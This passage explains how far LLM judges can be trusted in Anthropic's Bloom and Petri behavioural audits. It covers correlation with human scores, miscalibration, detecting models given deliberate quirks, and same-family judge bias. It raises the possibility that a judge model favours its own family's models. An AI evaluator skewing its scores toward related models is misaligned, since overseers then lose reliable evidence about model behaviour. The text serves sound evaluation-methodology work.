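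For Bloom's original release, Anthropic compared 11 judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. The choice of judge clearly matters, but the sample is small. The 95% interval for Opus 4.1 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.92, and each of the 12 behaviours covered had only three or four transcripts.

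Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. A judge that scored every transcript 2 points too low could still have a correlation of 1. Bloom's benchmark counts a behaviour as present when it scores 7 or higher, so that judge would miss every case that deserved a 7 or an 8. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.1 agreed especially well with people at the extremes of the scale, which makes such an error less likely for that judge. But the current examples use a newer judge, and Bloom now has a model write a separate rubric for each behaviour, so the published check doesn't cover the current setup.

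Anthropic also tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary Claude models from versions deliberately given a quirk. Bloom succeeded for nine of ten quirks, and a manual review found that the ordinary model behaved similarly on the tenth. This shows that Bloom detects large differences, but real audits may depend on smaller ones.

How many judges an audit needs depends on its purpose. In the first version of Petri, as Anthropic described it, judges pick out the most concerning transcripts for people to read. One judge is enough for this, because a false alarm only wastes reading time. To find out what the judge misses, people should also read a random sample of the low-scoring transcripts. If a sample of 100 contains nothing serious, the judge is probably missing serious problems in fewer than 3% of the low-scoring transcripts.

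Comparing models from different developers requires more than a single judge from one of them. Bloom's first benchmark covered 16 models with Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator at every stage, and Claude models had the lowest rates of bad behaviour overall. They may well have behaved best, but the evaluator may also have favoured its own family. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models produced 362 transcripts per target, and judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. This is stronger evidence, although both had related models among the judges and the auditors. Publishing each judge's scores separately would show whether the result holds when each model's related judge is left out.

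A decision to release a model is harder to reverse, and the most serious failures may be the hardest to notice. If the model under test is a Claude model, the judge in the current examples is from the same family. The developer should then add an unrelated judge, have people label transcripts for each behaviour that could block the release, and use a program to check what the model did wherever the simulated tools record it.
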